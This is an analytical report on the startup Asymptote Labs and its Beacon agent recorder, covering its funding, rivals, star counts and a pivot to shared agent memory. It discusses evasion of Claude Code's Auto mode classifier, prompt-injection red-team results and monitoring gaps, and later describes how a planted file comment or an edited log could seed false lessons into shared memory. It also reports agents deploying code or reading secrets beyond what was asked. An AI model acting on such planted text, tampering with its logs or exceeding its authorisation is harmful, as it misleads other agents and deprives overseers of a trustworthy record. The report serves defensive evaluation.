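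The stress test used 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how precise the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that did, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

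BestHub seems right that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The stress test concentrated on vague requests, where it's hardest to tell what the developer had authorised. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human checking, and people could reasonably disagree about many of the cases. The test also ran on Sonnet 4.6, an older model. But developers do give vague instructions, so the 17% may not apply to a particular buyer.

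Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert attacks into recorded coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On that hidden set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This result is more convincing than one from a test on the attacks Anthropic had studied.

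The most impressive result came from a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which 72 prompt injection scenarios, tried ten times each, all failed against three Claude models in Auto mode. But without Auto mode or any permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves rather than the guardrail. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with automatic review. The attacks' designers had tuned them against an older Claude model, so the test wasn't set up to favour Claude in that respect.

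Buyers can compare Asymptote's platform with these figures, but they would still need tests of the platform itself, since its method may be entirely different. Auto mode comes with Claude Code, and Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's extra work in August. To be worth buying for a company that uses only Claude Code, a paid platform would need to catch things that Auto mode misses or enforce rules that the company can't set there.

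### How often people approve

Asking the developer when a rule doesn't clearly allow or block an action may add little protection, because people approve almost every request. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's first post on Auto mode, and 97% according to its August article.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. In the example with 100,000 tool calls, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, against 3% of individual permission requests. That difference is a better clue to their attention, since they do object when they have something substantial to read.

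Anthropic's experiment gives stronger evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

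The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading carefully. Careful developers may refuse more, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than someone whose live servers are at risk. Even so, a rule that refers every doubtful action to a person will cause approval fatigue.

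People refused only six commands that Auto mode had allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People are more useful for a few serious decisions, where they have time to read. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because developers may choose manual approval for riskier work.

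A product like Asymptote's should therefore use the "ask" answer more sparingly than its other answers. In the billing example, a developer who had already approved 50 searches and test runs might approve the deployment too. They would be more likely to notice the mismatch if the request showed the original task next to the `kubectl` command.

### Watching before blocking

A company can find out how many false alarms a rule would cause before it lets the rule block anything. Kontext's observe mode lets customers see how its policies would apply without interrupting anyone's work. Hooks in numbat also start by only recording.

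McRee describes how to move a numbat rule from watching to blocking. An administrator copies the rule's file into a folder the company controls, sets `enforce` to true and raises the version number. They then check all the rules for errors and reinstall the hook with blocking switched on. The procedure is slightly laborious, but that is reasonable for a change that could interrupt every developer in the company.

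If a rule against `kubectl apply` records 40 matches in two weeks and 39 turn out to be routine, the company could narrow the rule to live servers, or exempt the team that runs them, and watch for another two weeks. This measures the false alarm rate on the company's own work, which no vendor's test can do.

Monitoring can't reveal harmful actions that the rules miss, because an action triggers an alert only if it matches a rule. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in October 2026 that even OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps.

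To estimate how many harmful actions go unblocked, a company has to stage some and count how many get through. A buyer could do this during a trial of Asymptote's platform, using a harmless stand-in for the billing deployment. The buyer should try the command directly, inside a script and after a vague request, in every harness its developers use. It should also test once with the checking service switched off.

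## October 2026: the seed round and the market it entered

Asymptote announced its seed round on Tuesday 20 October 2026, five months after it released Beacon. Tower Research Ventures led the $5.5 million round. Lytical Ventures, 1984 Ventures and South Park Commons, which had already backed the founders through its fellowship, also invested. D'Souza told AlleyWatch that the company would use the money to hire more engineers, develop its product faster and reach more companies. If each employee costs roughly $250,000 a year, $5.5 million would support ten people for a little over two years, by which time the company would need substantial sales or another round.

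According to Stanciuc, Asymptote did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders can't tell what share of the company the new investors own. The round valued Asymptote at $27.5 million if they bought a fifth of it, or $55 million if they bought a tenth.

D'Souza and Itzikowitz both call the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company accepted, but neither says how much more. Some of the money may have been promised before Beacon existed. South Park Commons' standard terms promise $600,000 for a company's next round, which would be about a ninth of the $5.5 million if Asymptote had those terms.

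### An investor that is testing the product

Tower Research Ventures says in *A Foundation for Growth* that it backs startups from the first idea to the seed round and offers them technical and business help. It had already shown some interest in AI security in August 2025, when it advertised a talk in New York on the security flaws of generative AI, including prompt injection and malicious MCP tools.

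Asymptote told Stanciuc that the security team of its parent, Tower Research Capital, is testing Beacon on the trading firm's computers. According to AlleyWatch's summary, the firm discovered the founders while running that test. The order matters because a security team choosing a free tool it needs is better evidence of demand than a team trying a product its employer has already invested in.

A trading firm has good reason to test rigorously, because its code contains its trading strategies and an agent that leaked them or changed a live trading system could quickly cost it a lot of money. The test may also have let Tower's investors verify claims about Beacon that others had to take on trust.

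Still, as a shareholder, Tower now profits if other companies buy from Asymptote, so its use of Beacon isn't an independent recommendation. The test involves the free recorder, and Asymptote has not said that Tower uses the paid platform, which has to earn the investors' money back. Stanciuc doesn't give the test's results or the number of machines. If Tower becomes a paying customer, later investors will want to know how much of Asymptote's revenue comes from Tower.

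### Customers without names

Asymptote says that security teams already use its tools in production, though Stanciuc notes that the company named none of them. Itzikowitz writes that organisations use both Beacon and the paid platform in production, but also names none. According to AlleyWatch, financial firms and other regulated companies are leading early adoption. Tower, a financial firm, could be one of the early users.

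"In production" could mean ten laptops or ten thousand, and it could include a company that runs Beacon for free and has never paid Asymptote.

The claims have grown since the summer. In early June, D'Souza wrote that regulated enterprises were "exploring" Beacon, and he told Help Net Security about early design partners, companies that try an unfinished product and advise on it. Some of these companies may well have moved to regular use by October. That is easy to believe for a free program that needs no account, but it would be quick for a paid product at a bank, where the security review of a new supplier can take months.

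Security companies often keep their customers' names private, partly because attackers would like to know which defenses a company uses. Certiv (2026), a rival startup, mentions only "early customers". Opsin (2026), however, says it has nearly 20 enterprise customers and names four, including the software company UiPath and Wellstar Health System. Mintive, which launched its product in February, has more than 50 customers, including Coursera and the University of Michigan, according to Inc. Russia. Named customers can make a startup look better than it is (Mintive's chief executive was Coursera's first employee), but a buyer can call them and ask how well the product works.

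### Two surveys of demand

Without customers to ask, an outsider has to look elsewhere for evidence of demand. Two surveys from 2026 found that nearly nine in ten organisations had had trouble with AI agents or tools in the past year, but both were sponsored by companies that sell products to address such trouble.

| | AvePoint | Delinea |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes | 2,254 IT leaders, plus 2,250 employees |
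| What counted | At least one security breach or incident related to an AI agent | An AI tool or agent accessing sensitive data beyond what its task required |
| Share of organisations | 88.4% | 87% |
| What the sponsor sells | A product that lists and controls agents in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace | Software that controls access to company systems |

AvePoint commissioned its survey from Osterman Research, which published it in June as *The State of AI 2026* (2026). The respondents worked in financial services, healthcare and government, according to AvePoint's *The State of AI in 2026* (2026). These cautious, regulated sectors are a reasonable match for the customers Asymptote wants.

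The 88.4% is hard to interpret because AvePoint describes it in two ways. In AvePoint's *Why Do 88% of Organizations Get Breached by AI Agents?* (2026), it is the share of organizations that suffered a "breach", which suggests stolen data or an intruder. On its page for the full report, AvePoint uses "incident" for what appears to be the same finding, and an incident can be much milder. The most common type of incident was data leakage, which Inc. Russia describes as an agent disclosing or storing confidential data. By that description, an agent that saved a customer's address in the wrong folder might count.

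AvePoint also describes its 50.1% figure for leakage in two inconsistent ways, as a share of all organisations and as a share of those that had a breach. If the second is correct, about 44% of the whole sample had a leak.

Another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, found a much lower figure. In it, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The surveys used different samples and probably different definitions. Because the figure nearly halves from one to the other, it isn't a good measure of how often agents do damage, though even 47% would be a lot of potential customers.

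Delinea (2026) asked about something closer to D'Souza's billing example, in which the agent read a file of secrets that it didn't need for a unit test. Delinea's headline reports that 87% of organisations "saw" an AI tool go beyond its scope. But according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), the IT leaders "reported or suspected" such access, so the figure seems to include unconfirmed suspicions. It also covers AI tools that are not agents.

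Delinea's detection questions are more useful for judging Asymptote's market. About 51% of organisations check AI access against their policies in real time. Fewer than one in five detected the most recent case as it happened, and 55% of those that had a case took at least a day to find it. Enforcement at the moment of action was weakest in build pipelines and in Kubernetes, the system that `kubectl` controls. Many companies would therefore have struggled to stop the billing deployment at the point where it did harm.

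Companies may not need a recorder, however. Delinea's own remedy is to control what agents can access, and 42% of the IT leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. An agent without credentials for the live servers could not have deployed anything to them, whether or not Beacon was on the laptop. A company with a limited budget might sensibly fix its permissions first.

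In AvePoint's survey, 62.4% of organisations planned to spend more on tools that monitor whether agents' actions follow policy, the most popular planned investment in governance. Even more, four in five, named securing the data used to train AI as a priority. Respondents could name several plans without having the money for any. AvePoint's own product is for agents built in office software, so some of the money may go to similar tools rather than to products that watch coding agents.

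### How the round compares

By October 2026, buyers could choose from many startups that promised to show what AI agents do. Their products run at different points, which affects what each one can record and block.

Certiv installs its software on employees' computers and intercepts agents' actions there. Manifold (2026) also monitors agents on employees' computers but calls itself "agentless". In security, "agent" can mean a small monitoring program, and Manifold says it uses a company's existing infrastructure instead of adding one. Kontext puts its control point between agents and their tools, according to Tech.eu. Mintive sells two gateways. One controls which cloud services and actions an agent can use through MCP, and the other routes requests to different models and limits spending. Opsin connects to the AI platforms a company has approved, such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise,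 and compares each agent's purpose with its access and actions.

| Company | Amount | Date in 2026 | Where the product sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certiv | $4.2 million (pre-seed) | 16 March | On the laptop |
| Manifold | $8 million (seed) | 18 March | On the laptop |
| Straiker | $64 million | June | Unclear; it tests and monitors agents |
| Kontext | $4 million | September | Between agents and their tools |
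| Opsin | $21 million | 15 October | Connected to approved AI platforms |
| Asymptote Labs | $5.5 million (seed) | 20 October | On the laptop, in build pipelines and in the cloud |
| Mintive | $7 million (seed) | Autumn | At gateways to tools and models |

Asymptote's round is ordinary for a company of its age. It raised more than Certiv and Kontext and less than Manifold and Mintive, which had raised $11 million in total. The larger rounds went to companies that are further along, and they are a better guide to the competition. Zenity, an Israeli company building a security layer for agents, announced $125 million on 3 August, nearly 23 times Asymptote's round. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported both that round and a $3.6 million round for another startup, FriskAI. Fortune (2026) reported a $30 million round for Runlayer in June. Harmonic Security, which already had more than 100 corporate customers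 and over 90 staff, raised $50 million in the week before Asymptote's announcement.

Manifold is the closest match. It covers several of the same agents, argues as D'Souza does that gateways can't track what an agent does on a laptop, and announced its funding two months before Beacon came out. One of its investors, John Cowgill of Costanoa Ventures, said there was a window to define this category of product but that "it won't be open long". In March, Certiv was already promising to stop dangerous actions on the laptop in real time.

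In the billing example, a product on the laptop has an advantage. The `kubectl` command runs there with the developer's saved credentials, so it would never pass through an MCP gateway like Mintive's. A gateway between the agent and the model could find the tool call in the model's reply, but only if it had rules for reading them, and Inc. Russia mentions only routing and spending limits. When an agent runs on a vendor's website and reads files in a cloud service, Opsin might have a full record of that, while a program on the laptop might have none. A large company probably has both kinds of agent and may not want to pay two startups.

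Investors may be betting more on the size of the market than on any one product. AvePoint cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will invest more than $15 billion in platforms for managing agents by 2029. That category is broad, but the forecast helps explain why so many small companies could raise money for such similar ideas in one year.

### A free recorder and a paid platform

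Asymptote gives Beacon away and charges for the platform built on it, a model often called open core. The free program is meant to attract many of the platform's customers, since a security engineer can try it without a contract. If the trial goes well and the engineer's company wants to see all its agents in one view or block their actions, Asymptote can offer the paid product to people who already use and understand the data it needs.

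Beacon's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. That reassures customers, who could keep running Beacon if the startup failed. But Amazon, CrowdStrike or Manifold could also build Beacon's code into a competing product without paying.

D'Souza's pitch includes customers' ownership of their records. In his June essay he complained that many agent security products lock a company's activity data into formats the vendor controls, and AlleyWatch quotes him making a similar point in October. Offering this ownership probably helps Asymptote win customers, but it also makes it easier for them to leave, because a company that holds its own records in an open format can cancel the paid platform and keep its history.

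The platform therefore has to be worth buying for what it does with the records, but customers can already run detection rules for free without it. Bipsiq's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5 Million in Seed Funding* (2026) mentions controls against data leakage, insider threats and unsafe actions, as well as private deployment, which usually means running the software on servers the customer controls. Private deployment could matter a great deal to a bank, which would otherwise have to let a young company store its developers' prompts and some of its code.

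The free version also costs money to maintain, because Asymptote has to keep more than 20 integrations working while the harnesses and OpenTelemetry's conventions change. Every company that uses only the free version adds to that work without adding revenue. A seed round can pay for this for a while, but neither Stanciuc nor Itzikowitz reports any revenue to replace it.

### Who else could supply it

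The best argument for a separate supplier is that companies use several harnesses. Claude Code's Auto mode doesn't cover developers who work in Codex or Cursor, and Anthropic has little reason to write and maintain controls for its competitors' products. A company that keeps its rules in an independent layer could also switch agents without rewriting those rules, and coding agents improve quickly enough that many companies will want to switch.

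Conflict of interest is another reason to want independent records. Stanciuc writes that in October researchers reported taking over agents on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, with a single prompt, and that AWS disputed the findings. A customer in such a dispute would want a record that Amazon had not produced. Beacon could only partly provide one, because most of Asymptote's evidence comes from the companies that make and host the agents, even though it is independent of them as a business.

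Manifold says companies routinely exempt engineers from standard EDR rules because their normal work so closely resembles an attack. If so, ordinary endpoint security may be weakest on the machines where coding agents have the most access. Manifold has a product to sell, but its point fits with Sophos's findings.

The case against a separate supplier is that bigger companies already have products in this market. Inc. Russia lists Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, LangChain, New Relic and Rippling as suppliers of tools for managing agents, along with more than 40 startups from the accelerator Y Combinator.

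The model makers control the harnesses, so they can add a check without waiting for anyone else to expose a hook. Besides the controls already in Claude Code, Anthropic has a Compliance API that lets security products collect activity logs from its platform and, for Claude Enterprise customers, the text of conversations. Harmonic Security built its product's Claude integration on this API. The API leaves some room for outside companies, though Anthropic decides what data they receive.

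Cloud companies can add reporting on AI agents to services their customers already use. AWS has ready-made dashboards for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, which appear automatically once the agents send their data in the expected form. Managers can compare use and cost by team, department or person and export the figures, and engineers can set alarms on them. AWS therefore covers agents from several makers, as Asymptote does. But its dashboards don't block anything, and they contain only metrics, so an analyst couldn't use them to find out why an agent had run `kubectl`.

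CrowdStrike is the more serious threat. On 1 September CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, which uses the EDR program already on its customers' machines. Guardian finds AI agents on Windows and Mac computers, including unauthorised ones, which it can stop from running. It also connects the user's prompt and the agent's tool calls to the processes and files that followed. That would join the two kinds of record that Elastic has to match itself, including the process records that Beacon lacked in June. SiliconANGLE reported that the records go into CrowdStrike's own SIEM, with storage included.

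CrowdStrike's announcement warrants the same caution as Asymptote's. "Complete visibility" is a marketing claim, and the company gives no figures for missed actions or false alarms. It was still promising two parts for later, a gateway for AI traffic and a round-the-clock monitoring service. CrowdStrike explains how Guardian blocks a whole agent more clearly than how it would block one bad command from an approved agent, which the billing example requires. The agent inventory covers Windows and Mac machines, while many build pipelines run on Linux.

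CrowdStrike has a large advantage with its existing customers because it can add Guardian to their contracts without persuading them to install another program or approve another vendor. Asymptote can't match that with $5.5 million. Its best chance is probably with companies that use many different agents, run some of them in pipelines, and want to keep the records in a SIEM of their choice. Beacon can also forward its records to CrowdStrike's Falcon, so the two products can work together.

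The design partners D'Souza described in June used Beacon as the "missing agent visibility layer" beside CrowdStrike's products. By September, CrowdStrike was offering them its own layer, Guardian. They can keep using Beacon for free, but to persuade them to pay, Asymptote's platform would have to cover agents that Guardian misses or block actions that Guardian allows.

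## Autumn 2026: how widely Beacon is used and its turn to shared memory

The October announcement named no customers, but it included one number that outsiders can check, the growth in Beacon's GitHub stars. AlleyWatch and Itzikowitz both put that growth at more than 460% in September, and Stanciuc attributes the figure to the company. A star is a public bookmark that anyone with a free GitHub account can add to a project with one click. Itzikowitz calls the growth "remarkable developer adoption" and says it is turning into demand from companies.

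### Did the stars grow by 460%?

The *Asymptote-Labs/agent-beacon* page on Trendshift, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the stars Beacon gained each day from 16 September to 15 November. Beacon gained 3,051 stars in that period and had about 3,500 at the end. Subtracting the daily gains from that final total gives rough totals for September.

| When | Stars | Where the number comes from |
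|---|---|---|
| Early June | Just over 100 | D'Souza |
| July | 291 | SourcePulse |
| Start of 16 September | About 450 | Calculated from Trendshift |
| End of September | About 1,720 | Calculated from Trendshift |
| 15 November | About 3,500 | Trendshift |

Beacon's star total for 1 September is missing. Growth of 460% means the total rose to 5.6 times its starting level over the month, so Beacon would have started September with about 307 stars. That is hard to reconcile with its growth over the summer. SourcePulse counted 291 stars in July, 68 of them added in the previous 30 days. At that pace, Beacon would have had between 365 and 405 stars by 1 September, and its growth over the month would have been roughly 320% to 370%.

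The company's figure could still be right if growth almost stopped in August and Beacon then gained more than 140 stars in the first half of September. One popular post could bring in that many, though Beacon gained only seven in the five days from 16 September. A simpler possibility is that someone confused growing *by* 460% with growing *to* 460%. In that case, Beacon would have started the month with about 373 stars, which fits its growth over the summer. Even if it gained none in the first half of September, its total almost quadrupled over the month.

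Most of the stars arrived in short bursts. Beacon gained 1,045 from 21 to 24 September and 778 from 20 to 22 October, when Asymptote announced its funding. Those seven days account for 60% of the stars in Trendshift's two-month table. Another 251 stars on 2 and 3 November coincided with a launch on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. Together, the nine days account for 68%.

It isn't clear what started the September burst. Daily Dose of DS published its promotional walkthrough that month, which may have helped. Trendshift ranked Beacon fourth among Go projects on 21 September, and projects on trending lists gain more stars from people browsing them. AlleyWatch and Itzikowitz say Beacon reached number three on GitHub's global trending list. Trendshift shows it at number one on GitHub's Go list for a day, but doesn't show it on the global list.

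Interest faded quickly after the first burst, and Beacon gained 18 stars in the week before the funding announcement. The later publicity seems to have had a more lasting effect, since Beacon gained 110 stars in the week to 15 November. An X user exaggerated the growth on 2 November, writing that Beacon had gained more than 3,000 stars in two weeks. It had gained 1,238, and 3,000 was roughly its total since May.

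### What stars, clones and contributors measure

A star shows that someone noticed a project and liked the idea, or wanted to find it again. Many people who star a program never install it, and a bank's security team could run Beacon on a thousand laptops without starring it.

Cloning a project, which copies all its code to another computer, is a little closer to using it than starring it is. In early June, when Beacon had just over 100 stars, D'Souza reported 890 unique cloners and 5,616 clones in about two and a half weeks. The average cloner copied the code more than six times, which suggests that many were machines. A build pipeline may fetch a fresh copy on every run, and some security scanners copy new projects automatically. The count can also miss people who install Beacon through the package manager Homebrew, since they don't need to clone its repository. GitHub shows clone figures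 only to people who can change the project, so outsiders can't check D'Souza's numbers.

By mid-November, Beacon had accepted changes from six contributors, few for a project with 3,500 stars. Trendshift counts 660 merged pull requests in 61 days, or nearly two a day for each contributor. SourcePulse had counted 135 pull requests in 30 days in July, so the pace had more than doubled. Heavy use of coding agents would explain the pace.

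Most of the six probably work for Asymptote. GitHub users had also made 312 forks, personal copies they can modify, but few had sent back a change that the project accepted. The lack of outside contributions is a poor guide to how many people use Beacon, since most users of a security tool just want it to work. It matters more to a company counting on the open licence to protect it if Asymptote fails, because hardly anyone outside Asymptote seems to know the code well enough to take it over.

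These figures don't show how many machines run Beacon. Asymptote may not know either, because Beacon records locally and can work without sending data back to the company. As of early December, Asymptote did not appear to have published an installation count, newer clone figures or more news about customers.

### A new description

When Beacon launched in May, D'Souza called it an endpoint telemetry layer, and in June he wrote that it was for security and IT teams. By mid-November, its GitHub page described it as "The cross-harness, self-improving memory layer for AI agents", with no mention of security. X users were already calling it a memory layer on 21 October, the day after the funding announcement, so the change probably came between July and that date.

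The two products can share a log. A security analyst reads the record of a session to find out what an agent did wrong, and another agent can use it to avoid the same mistake. D'Souza told AlleyWatch in October that the data could help developers improve their agents' performance and "carry learnings forward across coding sessions", though the paid platform was still a security product.

The change makes business sense. A recorder monitors developers but mainly benefits their employer. Memory gives developers a reason to install Beacon before any security team asks for it. But the change also makes the stars Beacon gained in the autumn weaker evidence for the business that Asymptote's investors described, because a developer who is tired of correcting Codex may not want to pay for software that blocks its commands.

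Beacon also gained a new set of rivals. Trendshift lists agentmemory, with 30,400 stars, and ai-memory, with 15,900. Hivemind, which has 1,700, also turns recorded sessions into skills that different agents can reuse. In January, GitHub (2026) described a memory shared by Copilot's coding agent, command-line tool and code reviewer.

Memory that works across different makers' harnesses fills a gap. The software consultancy SSW explains that Claude Code and Codex each save their own notes in separate folders on the user's machine. Codex can therefore repeat a mistake that a developer has already corrected in Claude Code. A team can put the correction in a shared instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, but someone has to remember to add it.

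### How a session becomes a lesson

A case from Dosu, which sells shared memory for agents, shows what such a tool has to do. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) describes a Codex agent that was adding an AI model to Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. The agent's tests failed because they couldn't import another package in the same project. The package was there, but its compiled version was missing.

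With Beacon, a lesson from that session would reach another agent in four steps:

1. Beacon collects the session, including the failed test, the error message and whatever the agent did to fix it.
2. Software distils the session into a short lesson. It has to keep the cause, the missing compiled package, and drop details such as the name of the new AI model.
3. Someone or something reviews the lesson. An X user who summarised Beacon's instructions on 22 October wrote that it has to pass a review before other agents can use it. Another user wrote that Beacon saves corrections according to rules the user sets, so part of the review may be automatic.
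4. Another agent retrieves the lesson. It can search the memory with a tool call through MCP, or its harness can load a skill file, a set of written instructions for a particular kind of task.

Here is an invented skill file for the Vercel case:

```
---
name: run-sdk-tests
description: Use before running tests in this repository
---
Compile the shared packages before running any tests.
If a test cannot import @ai-sdk/provider-utils, the package
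is probably present but not yet compiled.
```

Source: Codex session 3f0a92d7, 2 September 2026
```

Distillation is harder than this example suggests. The database company Neo4j has a similar feature, and its *Agent Skills (Preview)* explains that the software must separate a repeatable procedure from incidental details. One session often doesn't contain enough evidence to do that. If the agent compiled the package and also changed a setting before the test passed, the log shows both actions but not which one fixed the problem.

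Retrieving memories is also difficult. Corvoysier (2026), in *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own*, introduces funes, a Hugging Face memory tool that uses the sessions already stored on a developer's computer. Corvoysier points out that a plain text search through ten thousand turns of conversation can't explain why a team abandoned a piece of software, so the tool needs an index, a way to rank the results, and a record of exactly where each one came from. Druga (2026), in *Memory Harnesses for Long-Running Research Agents*, similarly found in an experiment with a research agent that ranking mattered more than simply turning memory on.

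Beacon already gives every event a session identifier, so it is well placed to show which session each lesson came from. A reviewer who doubts a lesson could go back to that session, if the company has kept it.

### How much agents relearn

Dolezal's team examined 107 coding sessions on the Vercel project and found 68 facts that agents had relearned on different tickets. Agents learned the same build requirement in 59 of the sessions, across 40 tickets. They repeat a lot of work when they start each session without knowing what they learned in the last one.

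A company can't tell from that how much time a shared memory would save. If each rediscovery took three minutes, a perfect reminder would have saved about three hours over the 59 sessions. A lesson from a two-day search for a rare bug would be worth much more, but fewer agents would need it. The sessions also come from one project, and Dosu sells a product for the problem it measured.

Some lessons shouldn't be in a memory. Course slides from UT Austin recommend first asking whether the repository can enforce a fact. For example, the Vercel project could make its test command compile the packages automatically, so that neither agents nor people would have to remember to do it, whichever harness they used.

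Memory can also fail when the saved fact is true. Druga found that an agent could retrieve correct evidence and still give a wrong answer. A note about compiling packages might lead an agent to recompile everything whenever an import fails, even when the real cause is a misspelled name.

### Secrets in a shared memory

One X post that Trendshift collected warns that recorded sessions can include secrets and private code changes. This was already a risk when Beacon only kept records for security teams. A shared memory increases the risk because it is meant to pass material from one person's session to other people's agents.

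The most useful lessons may also be the most dangerous to share. If an agent spends an hour failing to reach a test database and then succeeds with a password from a `.env` file, a careless summary of the session would include the password. Automatic redaction could easily miss an ordinary password in a sentence, or a note about a customer's unreleased product that only one team should see.

A company could reduce the risk by sharing only the reviewed lessons and leaving the raw sessions where they are. It would also need to give each lesson the same access limits as the project it came from. Otherwise, an agent working for a contractor could retrieve a fact about code that the contractor has no permission to read.

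### Wrong and planted lessons

A mistake that would normally end with one session can mislead every agent that retrieves it from shared memory. When Dolezal's team checked an earlier collection of saved findings, the pages connected failures with their fixes but also contained incorrect file paths and a claim that its citation didn't support. An agent that follows a wrong path will probably get an error and recover. An unsupported claim about how the code works is more troublesome because it may never produce an obvious error.

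Lessons can also become wrong after someone has checked them. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a project's `AGENTS.md` file includes a note telling agents to use a workaround that the code needs. A developer later changes the code so that the workaround is no longer needed but leaves the note, which then misdirects every future session. The slides recommend updating the note in the same change as the code. That is easier with a file inside the project than with a separate memory, which may not detect that the code has changed.

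An attacker could plant a lesson. Suppose a comment in one of the billing files says that every change to the retry logic needs a fresh deployment. In D'Souza's example, an agent that followed the comment would cause one unwanted deployment. If Beacon then distilled the session into a lesson, agents in other harnesses could retrieve "deploy after changing the retry logic" as their own team's established practice. The attacker would need to mislead only one agent, and deleting the comment would not remove the lesson.

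An agent can normally edit Beacon's log, and shared memory makes that a more serious problem. When Beacon only recorded what agents did, someone could tamper with the log to hide evidence. If Beacon also draws lessons from the log, a false entry could influence what other agents do next.

Human review is the obvious defence, but approval fatigue could weaken it here too. A developer with 50 proposed lessons to read might accept them all, including the planted deployment rule, which would look reasonable. Reviewers would be more likely to catch it if Beacon showed the original comment beside the lesson and labelled that comment as text from a file, not an instruction from a colleague. A company could also automatically reject any lesson about deployments, credentials or permissions and have an engineer write those rules by hand.

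Shared memory can still be worthwhile. A lesson about compiling packages can do little harm even if it is wrong, and it could save many agents some trouble, so a team could reasonably start with such lessons. One X user wrote about Beacon that a hard part of agent memory is "knowing when to forget". To help with that, the team could give each lesson an expiry date and delete any that agents stop using.

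### Does the installer now choose the cloud?

In the summer, Beacon kept its records on the laptop by default, according to Help Net Security and SourcePulse. The X user who summarised the instructions on 22 October wrote that Beacon is still presented as local first, but that its setup wizard preselects a service called Beacon Cloud, so anyone who wants to keep everything on the laptop has to choose "Local".

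If that is correct, it reverses one of Beacon's main privacy protections for people who accept the suggested settings. But the claim rests on that one post, which doesn't explain what the cloud option uploads. Sending Asymptote only reviewed lessons would be very different from sending it every prompt and command. The post also doesn't say whether the wizard warns the user, or whether the default applies when a company installs Beacon on employees' laptops through a management system.

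A hosted service is a natural addition to a shared memory, since two developers' agents can't share lessons that stay on one laptop, but it can be opt-in. Hugging Face's funes, for example, works locally, and users who want their memory on several machines can copy it to an online dataset that is private by default.

A company can check Beacon's behaviour in an afternoon by running the installer on a spare laptop containing invented code and watching which servers it contacts. It should repeat the test after updates, because Beacon's contributors were merging about 11 changes a day in the autumn, any of which could change a default.
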